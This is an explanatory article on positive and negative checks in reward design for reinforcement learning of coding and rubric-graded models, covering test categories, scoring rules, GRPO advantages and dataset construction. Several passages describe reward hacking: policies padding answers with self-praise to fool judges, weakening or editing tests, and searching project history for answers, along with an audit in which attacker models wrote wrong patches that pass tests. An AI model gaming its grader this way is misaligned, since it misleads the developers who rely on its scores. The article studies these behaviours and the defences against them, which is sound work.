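# Positive and Negative Rubrics in Reward Design

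## What positive and negative checks are

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at a task. A grading program gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a general term for anything that turns a situation into an action.

When a task has one right answer, as in arithmetic, the reward can come from comparing the model's answer with the right one. Most tasks have no single right answer, so developers build the reward from many small checks. Positive checks test for something wanted, such as a bug that no longer occurs or a fact that a good answer should contain. Negative checks test for something unwanted, such as a feature that used to work and now fails, dangerous advice, or a trick that fools the grader.

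Two invented tasks serve as examples. In the duration task, a small code library has a function that converts text such as "45s" or "2h" to seconds. A user reports that "1h30m" produces an error, and the policy has to edit the library so that combined units work. In the headache task, a person who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, asks whether they can safely take ibuprofen for a headache, and the policy has to write the answer.

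A test suite, which is a set of short programs that each run the library and either pass or fail, can grade the duration task. Grading the headache task requires reading the answer, so developers write a rubric, a list of short statements about the answer, called criteria, each with a weight. A second language model, the judge (many papers say "verifier"), reads the answer and decides which criteria hold. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on medical and science questions this way, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

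### Comparing attempts within a group

Whether 0.6 is a good reward depends on how hard the task is. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by having the policy make several attempts at the same prompt and comparing them with one another. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, who trained coding models, used eight. Each attempt gets a group-relative advantage:

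advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that two of eight attempts at the duration task earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. Some related algorithms don't divide by the standard deviation, or compare each attempt only with the average of the others.

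So only differences within the group count. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, *RePO* (2025) points out, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A check is saturated if every attempt in a group passes it or every attempt fails it. When the reward is a sum of checks, a saturated check shifts all eight rewards by the same amount, and the subtraction removes it. When the reward is all-or-nothing, 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise, a test that all eight attempts fail does more harm because it reduces every reward in the group to zero. Xu and colleagues found that under an all-or-nothing reward, on average only 47.9% of groups contained any non-zero advantage.

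### Tests before and after a change

The term "fail-to-pass" goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects. For each request, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues had the change that the project's developers had accepted. This known correct change is called the reference solution, or gold patch. They ran the tests on the code without it and then with it, so every test has two results. *SWT-Bench* (2024) abbreviates the four possible pairs of results with arrows (F→P, P→P and so on).

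| Label | Original code | With the reference solution | Example in the duration task | Use to a grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | fails | passes | "1h30m" gives 5400 | Evidence that the requested change is there |
| Pass-to-pass | passes | passes | "2h" gives 7200 | Evidence that existing behaviour survives |
| Pass-to-fail | passes | fails | "1h30m" produces an error | None, since the request makes the test obsolete |
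| Fail-to-fail | fails | fails | "1.5h" gives 5400, a separate known bug | Little, since it lies outside the request |

The labels describe the reference solution, and the grader later reruns the tests on the policy's attempt. According to SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of the benchmark's grading code, a pass on a fail-to-pass test counts as "resolution" and a pass on a pass-to-pass test as "maintenance". An attempt fully resolves the task only if it passes every test of both kinds. Passing a fail-to-fail test is "extra credit" that doesn't affect the verdict, and the grader ignores pass-to-fail tests.

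A regression is working behaviour that a change breaks. It usually shows up as a pass-to-pass test that fails on the policy's attempt. A pass-to-fail test also goes from passing to failing, but that is not a regression, because the old test required an error for "1h30m" that the user wants removed.

Some tests fit no row of the table. In compiled languages, a test may refer to a class that the fix introduces, so it cannot run on the original code. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile-app repairs, labels such tests none-to-pass. When a project's developers write their tests first, a task can have none-to-pass tests but no fail-to-pass tests.

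A fail-to-pass test proves only that it distinguishes two particular versions of the code, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The test may cover a single example of the requirement, or depend on the exact message that the reference solution prints. An attempt can also match the reference on that example and break something elsewhere, so the paper recommends reporting the repair and the absence of regressions as separate results.

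### The same split in a rubric

A rubric for the headache task might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 |
| Suggests paracetamol, or a talk with a pharmacist | +3 |
| Tells the user to stop taking lisinopril | −5 |
| Assures the reader that the answer is complete and accurate | −2 |

A positive criterion adds reward when a wanted property is present, while a negative criterion removes or withholds reward when an unwanted one is present. The lines about blood pressure and paracetamol function like fail-to-pass tests, and the lines about stopping lisinopril and about self-praise serve as guards, like pass-to-pass tests.

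The parallel is limited because a code library comes with old tests, and running them shows which behaviour to protect. An answer to a medical question has no earlier version, so the rubric writer has to anticipate each fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) argues that this is much harder than listing the facts an answer should contain, since one can hardly list all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

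Rubrics can cover more than text. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a screenshot of software with a graphical interface, along with a rubric of what must, must not and may appear. The "may" list keeps the judge from failing a screen over harmless variation.

When a reward is a sum of weights, points earned on some criteria can offset failures on others. An answer that makes both good points but also tells the user to stop lisinopril gets 5 + 3 − 5 = 3 points, the same as a harmless answer that only suggests paracetamol. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a response misses a critical criterion and recovers the lost reward from easier ones. One remedy is a gate, a check that must hold before any other credit in its group counts. Peng and colleagues put a gate before their judge, so if the program's internal state is wrong,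 the attempt fails even if the screen looks correct.

### Two jobs for a negative check

Some negative checks protect existing behaviour or quality from ordinary mistakes. Examples are the test that "2h" still gives 7200 and the criterion about stopping lisinopril.

The criterion about self-praise has a different purpose, which is to discourage reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while failing to achieve the goal it stands for, or moving away from that goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A policy judged by a language model can also find ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of themselves that fooled the judge. Such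 a passage doesn't help the person with the headache, and the negative criterion is meant to keep it from raising the reward.

Exploits of this kind are hard to rule out in principle. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. They proved that, over the full range of possible policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The theorem does not show whether training will reach the policies in question, but it does mean that a rubric author should not expect a longer list of guards to close every gap.

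The grading code behind SWE-bench contains several guards of this second sort, which protect the measurement rather than the library. A test can be skipped instead of passing or failing. The grader accepts a skipped pass-to-pass test but counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure, because otherwise a patch could be marked fully resolved by making all of those tests skip. A patch can also print its own "PASSED" lines into the log, so the grader compares the log with the exit status of the test command.

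Rubrics often group checks that catch cheating with checks that protect against other faults. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rubrics for code changes. Their Integrity category covers weakening tests, which is cheating, as well as mass renames and sweeping rewrites, which are only poor practice. The distinction matters to whoever writes the checks because the two kinds draw on different sources. Old tests and domain experts supply the protective checks, while checks against cheating require observing what earns undeserved reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates that search by having a language model read groups of responses with their scores and write negative criteria for flaws it finds in the higher-scoring ones, such as padding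 and formulaic openings.

### Aim and form

The sign of a check's weight does not reliably show what the check is for. "Tells the user to stop taking lisinopril" at −5 and "Does not tell the user to stop taking lisinopril" at +5 guard against the same fault. The first gives a safe answer 0 and a harmful one −5, while the second gives them 5 and 0. The gap is 5 points either way, and subtracting the group average removes the constant difference between the two versions. They do differ if the scoring rule raises negative totals to zero, because the negative check then can't lower the score of an answer whose total is already zero or below.

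Published rubrics often state guards in the positive form. Gunjal and colleagues label their guards "pitfalls" but phrase them as things to get right, such as avoiding misinformation, and give them a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential content. In the coding rubrics of Raghavendra and colleagues, every weight is 1, 2 or 3, including those on the rules against cheating. Neither set has negative weights, so the sign of a weight doesn't show which checks are guards. A pass on a pass-to-pass test also counts in the attempt's favour, although the test is meant to catch damage.

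Seeing how a rubric divides its reward requires sorting its criteria by content. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to do this for 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, in datasets where every weight was positive. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria aimed at undesirable properties carried 8.6%, and that figure includes items that require the judge to verify that a claim is true, so pure prohibitions carried even less.

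### What an attempt that does nothing scores

The do-nothing baseline is the score of an empty answer or an unchanged repository. By definition, an unchanged repository passes every pass-to-pass test and fails every fail-to-pass test. A blank reply to the headache question contains no harmful advice or praise, but it also contains none of the facts. Guards alone therefore cannot teach a task, because an empty answer gets full marks and a real attempt can at best match it. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patches, where those that failed the benchmark's tests lost points on scope, requirements and runtime behaviour but often still scored well on Integrity.

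Adding a few positive checks may not be enough. Suppose the duration task has two fail-to-pass tests and ten pass-to-pass tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The unchanged library scores 10/12, or 0.83. An attempt that makes both combined-unit cases work but breaks three old ones scores 9/12, or 0.75, so training pushes the policy towards leaving the code alone. Real tasks are even more unbalanced. In the benchmark of Jimenez and colleagues, 60% of tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, while the median task has 51 further tests for existing functionality.

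Xu and colleagues measured the effect in training. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the average penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of positive advantages went to patches that did not change the pass rate. Performance collapsed early in the run. A variant that balanced the two kinds of test avoided the collapse, which supports their explanation that the imbalance had made the policy too conservative.

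Designers can set the baseline to zero instead. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, so an unchanged repository earns nothing. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores the change in test results from the starting point: 0 for untouched code, 1 for a complete repair without regressions, and less than 0 for serious damage. A rubric's baseline depends on whether avoiding a fault earns credit. It does in Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, which would give a blank reply to the headache question 7 of 15 points.

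Abstention also distorts measurements of regressions. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a coding agent a map of the tests that each edit put at risk and told it to write tests first. The share of pass-to-pass tests it broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. But the agent also submitted an empty patch on 26 of 100 tasks, up from 14, and fully fixed 29 issues, down from 31. On one task, the plain agent broke all 80 pass-to-pass tests, while the agent with the map submitted nothing. Alonso and colleagues leave empty patches out of the regression count, so part of the improvement may come from tasks dropping out of the count.

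Positive checks alone, by contrast, set no limit on how the policy reaches the goal. If the grader runs only the two fail-to-pass tests, an attempt can replace the whole function with one that accepts only combined units and still get full marks, even though "45s" now produces an error. In the experiment by Alonso and colleagues, the plain agent broke 562 previously passing tests over the 100 tasks, about 6.5 for each patch it submitted, and three of its patches failed every pass-to-pass test run on them.

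## Building tests for the fix and tests for existing behaviour

Writing fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests by hand for thousands of coding tasks would be slow, so Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from work that programmers had already done. Their method, which most later training sets follow in some version, starts with pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge. A pull request that fixes a bug often links to the bug report and contains both the corrected code and new tests.

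### From a pull request to a task

Suppose the maintainers of the duration library have merged a pull request that makes "1h30m" work. Turning the pull request into a training task takes six steps.

1. Split the merged change into a fix patch, which edits the library's code, and a test patch, which adds tests for combined units.
2. Restore the repository as it stood before the merge, and delete the later history, because it contains the fix.
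3. Apply the test patch alone and run all the tests. The "1h30m" test fails and the "2h" test passes.
4. Apply the fix patch too and run all the tests again. Now both pass.
5. Compare the two runs, keep the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and discard the others.
6. Repeat the runs, and discard any test whose result varies.

The policy receives the old code and the bug report, but not the fix patch, which is used only to show that the tests can be passed.

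Few pull requests are suitable. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) selects merged ones that resolve a reported issue and edit test files, in actively maintained projects with more than 10,000 lines of code. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and kept about one million after filtering for size, tests and linked issues. A language model then separated each change into a fix patch and a test patch.

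Getting old code to run is often the hardest part, since every project has its own dependencies and build commands. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 runnable tasks from 11 Python projects, along with 64,689 issues from 358 projects without runnable environments. Newer pipelines give this job to language models. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) uses one agent to set up the environment, another to create tests and a third to write the problem description. It produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests.

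Chen and colleagues use a single agent to install the software and write a grading script. The agent has one command that applies the fix patch and another that removes it, so it can try its script on both versions. The pipeline accepts a script only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code. If the script is rejected, the agent sees the result and tries again. This loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests.

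The agent could also satisfy that condition with a script that searches the source files for a line from the fix and never runs any code. Such a script would reject a correct repair that was worded differently and accept a broken one that contained the right line. So the language model that powers the agent separately inspects each finished script, and the pipeline rejects any that only search for text. The pipeline produced 807,693 tasks.

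Each script from Chen and colleagues returns a single pass or fail, and their method has no separate step for collecting pass-to-pass tests. A task therefore penalizes a regression only if its script runs a test that catches it. A script that runs the whole test file would catch a broken "2h", but one that runs only the "1h30m" test would miss it.

Some pipelines create the bug themselves. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to insert bugs into working code. The original code is then the reference solution, and the existing tests that now fail form the fail-to-pass set. Because many randomly placed bugs fall in code that no test covers, the pipeline first records which functions each test runs and places bugs only in those functions. This raised the share of usable tasks from 35.0% to 50.7% across 25 repositories.

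### Removing unstable tests

A test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change in the code. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) traced most such cases to calls to outside services and small differences in floating-point arithmetic. They ran the tests 50 times and removed every task with inconsistent results. This step and filters for size, clarity and faulty tests reduced the set from 21,336 tasks to 7,249.

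Large pass-to-pass sets make the problem worse. If 40 old tests each fail at random 1% of the time, independently, a perfect repair passes all of them only 67% of the time. Requiring every test to pass would give no reward to a third of perfect repairs. Fifty trial runs reliably expose a test that fails one time in ten, but have only about a 39% chance of exposing one that fails one time in a hundred.

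### Which old tests to keep

The request for combined units makes one old test obsolete, the one that expects "1h30m" to produce an error. If the pull request edits that test to expect 5400, the new version fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it joins the fail-to-pass set. If the pull request doesn't change the test, the test fails once the fix patch is applied, and the comparison in step 5 removes it.

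The usual rule is therefore to keep an old test if it still passes with the reference solution. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) applies this rule to 1,000 repository tasks that experts wrote for the data company Surge AI. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to tasks that a language model generates, requiring the existing test suite to remain stable after the reference solution is applied.

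This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to decide which behaviour the request was meant to change. But it treats all behaviour that the reference solution happened to preserve as required. Suppose an old test checks the exact wording of the error message for "abc". The maintainers' fix did not change that message, so the test stays, and an equally good fix that rewords the message counts as a regression.

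Old tests also protect only what somebody thought to test. Mehta and colleagues therefore list in the request what must stay the same, and in about half of their tasks the author added hidden tests of existing behaviour. In one web evaluation task, for example, the policy had to stop page elements from jumping around during loading while keeping the visible elements, styling and analytics. Before training, the policy eliminated all movement, partly by deleting two components. After training, it kept them and changed how the page applied their visual effects.

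### What the policy sees

The old tests are part of the repository, so the policy can normally read and run them, but most pipelines hide the new ones. Xu and colleagues let the policy run the repository's existing tests but hide the additional benchmark tests and the grading scripts.

Hiding the new tests prevents the policy from writing code that handles only the tested cases. It also gives the policy an incentive to test its own work against the request. Mehta and colleagues describe a task that required default parameter values to work in both anonymous and named functions. The untrained model handled and tested only the anonymous form. All its own tests passed, but its code failed both hidden test suites. The trained model started from the named example in the request and then tried several other forms.

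The drawback is that the request has to contain everything the hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues gave their policy three descriptions of the same task, keeping the code, reference solution and tests fixed. The task was to find the narrowest interval that covers a given share of the data. One description didn't say whether points on the boundary count, and no attempt succeeded. A second defined this precisely, and half the attempts succeeded. A third named the function, the failing input and the error message, and every attempt succeeded.

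Descriptions taken from real pull requests often have gaps of this kind. The Qwen Team (2026) writes in *The Verification Horizon* that the full intent may depend on offline discussions or a project's habits. Some of the requests they examined referred to private Slack conversations, and some tests required the policy to reproduce a typing error from the original code. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that would have required the policy to guess the name of a function or module.

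The Qwen Team built an agent that inspects the code and judges whether a task's tests match the request. When the agent had the reference solution and some examples, human annotators agreed with about 76% of its approvals, and it approved about 87% of the tasks they found acceptable on this point. After the team filtered its training data with this agent, its model improved on two of three coding benchmarks and stayed about level on the third.

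### What the grader discards

A policy that can edit files could delete the "2h" test or change it to expect the wrong answer. Song and colleagues therefore extract the policy's changes as a patch and apply it to a fresh copy of the original repository, instead of grading the policy's working copy. Overwriting the test files with the grader's own versions before the tests run removes any edits the policy made to them.

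Kim and colleagues measured how often this protection was needed. An automatic search flagged 21.3% of their policy's attempts as suspicious, and a panel of three language models confirmed 2.5% as attempts to cheat. In most of these, the policy tried to weaken a test that the grader would use. None succeeded, because the grader replaced the edited files.

Overwriting files doesn't stop a policy from finding the answer elsewhere. Song and colleagues block two commands that display a project's history. Xu and colleagues replace the history with a single commit and switch off network access. The Qwen Team removes commits made after the pull request and monitors the policy's behaviour during training, since a stronger policy may find routes nobody anticipated. These precautions don't help when a test accepts a wrong fix.

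### Scoring 42 tests

Suppose the duration task ends up with 2 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests. The table scores four attempts under three rules.

| Attempt | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Share of all tests | All-or-nothing | Gated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repository | 0/2 | 40/40 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fix, three old tests broken | 2/2 | 37/40 | 0.929 | 0 | 0 |
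| Half the fix, nothing broken | 1/2 | 40/40 | 0.976 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full fix, nothing broken | 2/2 | 40/40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the score is the share of all tests passed, doing nothing still beats a full fix that breaks three old tests, as it did with only ten old tests. The size of the old suite doesn't affect this comparison, because a full fix scores below the unchanged repository whenever it breaks more old tests than there are new ones. A larger suite does shrink the difference in score between a perfect fix and doing nothing. In a real case from Xu and colleagues, the original code of the web library aiohttp passed 65 of 66 tests, so a perfect fix could raise the score only from 0.985 to 1.

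The usual reward is all-or-nothing, 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues make one exception, for attempts that run out of time, turns or text before the policy submits anything. About 20% of attempts ended this way early in training, and 24.3% of those had solved the task. Giving every cut-off attempt zero made the average reward fall and training eventually collapse. Song and colleagues now grade whatever code exists at the cutoff and give half the normal reward if it passes.

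All-or-nothing scoring removes the advantage of doing nothing, but it also treats half a fix like no fix. On hard tasks, this often leaves a group of attempts with nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all eight attempts get the same result is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

Mehta and colleagues put this at 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. Golubev and colleagues discard attempts that carry no signal. Kim and colleagues avoid most such groups by adjusting each new task until the current policy solves some attempts and fails others.

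Mehta and colleagues change the reward instead. They pay the share of fail-to-pass tests that an attempt passes, but only if it breaks no old test:

reward = (1 if all pass-to-pass tests pass, otherwise 0) × (fail-to-pass tests passed ÷ total fail-to-pass tests)

This is the "gated share" in the table. Half a fix now earns 0.5, while the full fix that breaks three old tests still earns nothing, so the policy can't make up for a regression by satisfying more of the request.

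Partial credit requires several fail-to-pass tests. With only one, the share passed is either 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to the all-or-nothing reward. This would happen in 60% of SWE-bench tasks. Mehta and colleagues' tasks suit the formula better because their requests list many separate requirements, each with its own checks.

Partial credit also depends on how many tests pass, which may not match how many requirements are met. In one evaluation task with 20 requirements, the untrained model placed two functions in the wrong part of the program. That one mistake caused 16 of the 137 tests for the requested behaviour to fail.

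### What each set teaches

The effect of each set of tests depends on which attempts pass it. For example, out of eight attempts at the duration task, two might make the full fix, three might make half of it, and three might change nothing, with none breaking an old test.

Under the gated share, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is 0.417. Each full fix gets an advantage of +1.35, each half fix +0.15 and each unchanged repository −1.05.

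Using the share of all tests passed as the reward gives exactly the same advantages. The 40 old tests are saturated, so deleting them would not change the advantages in this group. Dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small differences that the new tests make.

Now suppose that one of the two full fixes breaks three old tests and everything else stays the same.

| Attempt | Share of all tests | All-or-nothing | Gated share |
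|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix, nothing broken (1) | +1.62 | +2.47 | +1.85 |
| Full fix, three old tests broken (1) | −1.62 | −0.35 | −0.84 |
| Half the fix (3) | +0.54 | −0.35 | +0.50 |
| Unchanged repository (3) | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.84 |

The old tests now affect the reward under every rule. The damaging fix drops from a positive advantage to a negative one, and the clean fix's advantage rises because it no longer ties for the highest reward. But the rules differ in how heavily they penalise damage. Under the share of all tests, breaking three tests earns less than doing nothing. The gated share gives both the same reward, so the policy learns to prefer a clean fix but not that damage is worse than inaction. The all-or-nothing reward also scores them equally, and gives the half fixes that same reward.

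The rules differ even more when no attempt makes any progress. Suppose all eight attempts fail both new tests, and one of them also breaks five old tests. All-or-nothing and gated rewards give every attempt zero, so the policy learns nothing. When the reward is the share of all tests passed, the damaging attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and each of the other seven gets +0.35. Those seven include any attempt that changed nothing, so training makes inaction more likely. The advantages would be the same if the damaging attempt had broken only one test, because they are divided by the standard deviation. This helps explain why the policy that Xu and colleagues trained on the share of tests became so cautious.

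Old tests provide the most signal once the policy can already make the fix. If all eight attempts pass both new tests and one breaks an old test, only the old test provides any signal. In this case, all three rules give −2.47 to the damaging attempt and +0.35 to each of the others.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for how much a check contributes when the reward is a weighted sum and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the others. If k of n attempts pass a check with weight w, the average size of its contribution to the advantages is

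2wk(n − k) ÷ (n(n − 1))

The average score difference between two attempts on a check of weight w is zero when all attempts pass or all fail, however large w is. With eight attempts, it is 0.25w when one fails and 0.57w when four fail.

Real failures suggest that old tests are saturated more often than new ones. Mehta and colleagues examined 83 failed attempts by their untrained model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests, and found that 84% broke no old test. The median failed attempt also passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. Among the failures of Kim and colleagues' trained policy on a different benchmark, 69.8% never fixed the issue and 24.8% caused a regression.

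Random test failures are especially harmful in this setting. If one unstable old test fails in one of eight otherwise perfect attempts, that attempt receives −2.47 even though it has no fault.

### Training with a different balance

The most direct way to measure what a set contributes would be to train the same policy with both sets and again without that set. We found no published run of this kind. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who kept both sets and changed their weights.

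One of their rewards takes the harmonic mean of the two pass rates. If f is the share of fail-to-pass tests passed and p the share of pass-to-pass tests passed, then

reward = 2fp ÷ (f + p)

The harmonic mean removes the reward for inaction, because an unchanged repository has an f of 0 and so scores 0. But it penalises regressions only slightly when the old suite is large. In the 42-test example, a full fix that breaks three old tests scores 0.96, while a half fix that breaks none scores 0.67. The gated share ranks the half fix higher.

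Xu and colleagues also tried weights that change during training. If several tests pass and fail on exactly the same attempts, the method treats them as one test, so 40 old tests that always pass together count once. A group that every attempt passes gets no weight, and a group gets more weight when fewer distinct kinds of attempt pass it. An old test regains weight as soon as some attempts break it and others don't.

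Xu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with each reward and measured the share of tasks it solved on the first try. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that often involve several files, and the study used its 266 Python tasks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
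| All-or-nothing | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| Changing weights | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| Changing weights, plus credit for intermediate versions | 38.30% | 20.16% |

The balanced variant, which used the harmonic mean, avoided the early collapse but did no better than all-or-nothing scoring. The changing weights did better, especially on the harder benchmark. The average penalty for a regression was 1.08 times the average reward for progress with the full method, and 81.6% of positive advantages went to attempts that raised the pass rate. The last row also includes a separate technique, which grades the code each time the policy runs its own tests and credits the work done up to that point.

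Each of these rewards had only one training run. Xu and colleagues repeated the evaluation eight times, but that doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The 1.2-point gain from changing weights on SWE-bench Verified could be chance, while the 3.3-point gain on the harder benchmark is harder to attribute to chance. Neither result separates the effect of balancing old and new tests from that of favouring difficult tests, since the changing weights do both.

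The evidence for the gated share comes from a single large run. Mehta and colleagues used it to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on their 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. The run shows that a policy can improve under a strict penalty for regressions, but how much the penalty contributed is unknown, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a second model without it and the command-line tasks had no pass-to-pass tests.

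## What the two sets of tests catch and miss

A reward can be no more accurate than the tests behind it, however carefully the designer weights them. Tests can accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from studies that check whether tests correctly judged patches written by already trained agents. These studies show which patches a reward based on those tests would favor, but it takes a training run to find out what a policy would learn from that reward.

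### Wrong fixes that pass

In the duration task, a patch could return 5400 for the exact text "1h30m" and fail on every other duration that combines units. The patch would still pass if "1h30m" were the only new case in the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often a language model can find a wrong patch that passes.

The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan gave an attacker model the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and asked it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the benchmark's usual grading code on the patches for which the attacker's confidence was fairly high.

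Some of the patches that passed might have been correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference solution in two steps. The first step discarded patches whose changes matched the reference solution's text, ignoring spacing and comments. In the second step, another model wrote a short program, called a probe, that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The probe ran twice on the reference solution, to remove inputs whose results varied, and once on each remaining patch. A patch counted as an exploit if its result differed from the reference solution's on any remaining input, and a task counted as hackable if it had at least one exploit.

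With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. Comparing these patches with the reference solutions showed that on three of those tasks the attacker had only reproduced the reference, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. The problem was worse when Rajan hid the reference solution from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Over three runs, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference. When the correct fix is short, making it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

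| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference solution | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference solution | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. For example, the request for combined units doesn't specify what "1h1h" should return, so two correct patches could handle it differently.

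The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate reflects the attacker as well as the tests. In principle, a patch could store the right answer for every tested input, so almost any finite set of tests accepts some wrong patch. The audit measures how often a particular attacker finds such a patch with particular information and a limited number of tries. More tries reveal more hackable tasks. Each run with Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29, but the three runs together found 35.

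The rates therefore don't predict how often a policy would exploit the tests in training. A policy doesn't have the reference solution or instructions to cheat, and it usually doesn't have the new tests. But it makes far more attempts than the attacker did, and training reinforces whatever passes. The sample is also narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Rajan also checked whether finished agents benefit from weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the agents' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was nearly as large, 27.1 points, for all tasks where the attacker found any passing patch, right or wrong. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy these tasks are to pass. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs and allowed for this, a smaller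 effect of hackability remained, which chance would produce about 1.4% of the time.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan applied the same comparison to data already used to train a model. SWE-smith is a collection of coding tasks with artificially inserted bugs. The model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task, from this collection. The training set included a trajectory only if its final patch passed the tests, so the tests determined which examples the model learned from.

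Rajan probed 873 of these patches, one per task, leaving out those that matched the reference solution. Of those probed, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on an input that the bug report described. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of all patches probed), 91 to be harmless differences, such as the order of results, and 18 to be unclear.

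Some of the 60 patches judged wrong handled only the case in the tests, and others lacked security checks that the reference solution contains. A second model independently reviewed the 169 patches, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong, and called another 32 wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one model's verdict is enough. No person checked the verdicts, and all the reviewers came from the same family of models.

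Two other training sets had lower rates. In R2E-Gym, 26 of 485 probed patches (5.4%) were wrong, and in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 (2.3%) were. Two of those nine came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work in the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the bug report could earn the full reward.

Suppose that four of eight attempts at the duration task are correct, one is a wrong fix that handles only the tested example, and three fail. Under an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO gives all five passing attempts an advantage of +0.72, so training reinforces the wrong fix as much as each correct one.

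It is uncertain how much harm this does in practice. Rajan did not train a model with the wrong fixes removed and makes no claim about their effect. The audit cites *When the reward suite is leaky*, a GRPO experiment by Chuyifei Zhang that tested whether training suffers when tests accept some wrong answers. The experiment used short Python problems and found a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on held-out problems. The effect could be larger on repository tasks, where a policy has more ways to be partly right.

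### How many passing patches are wrong

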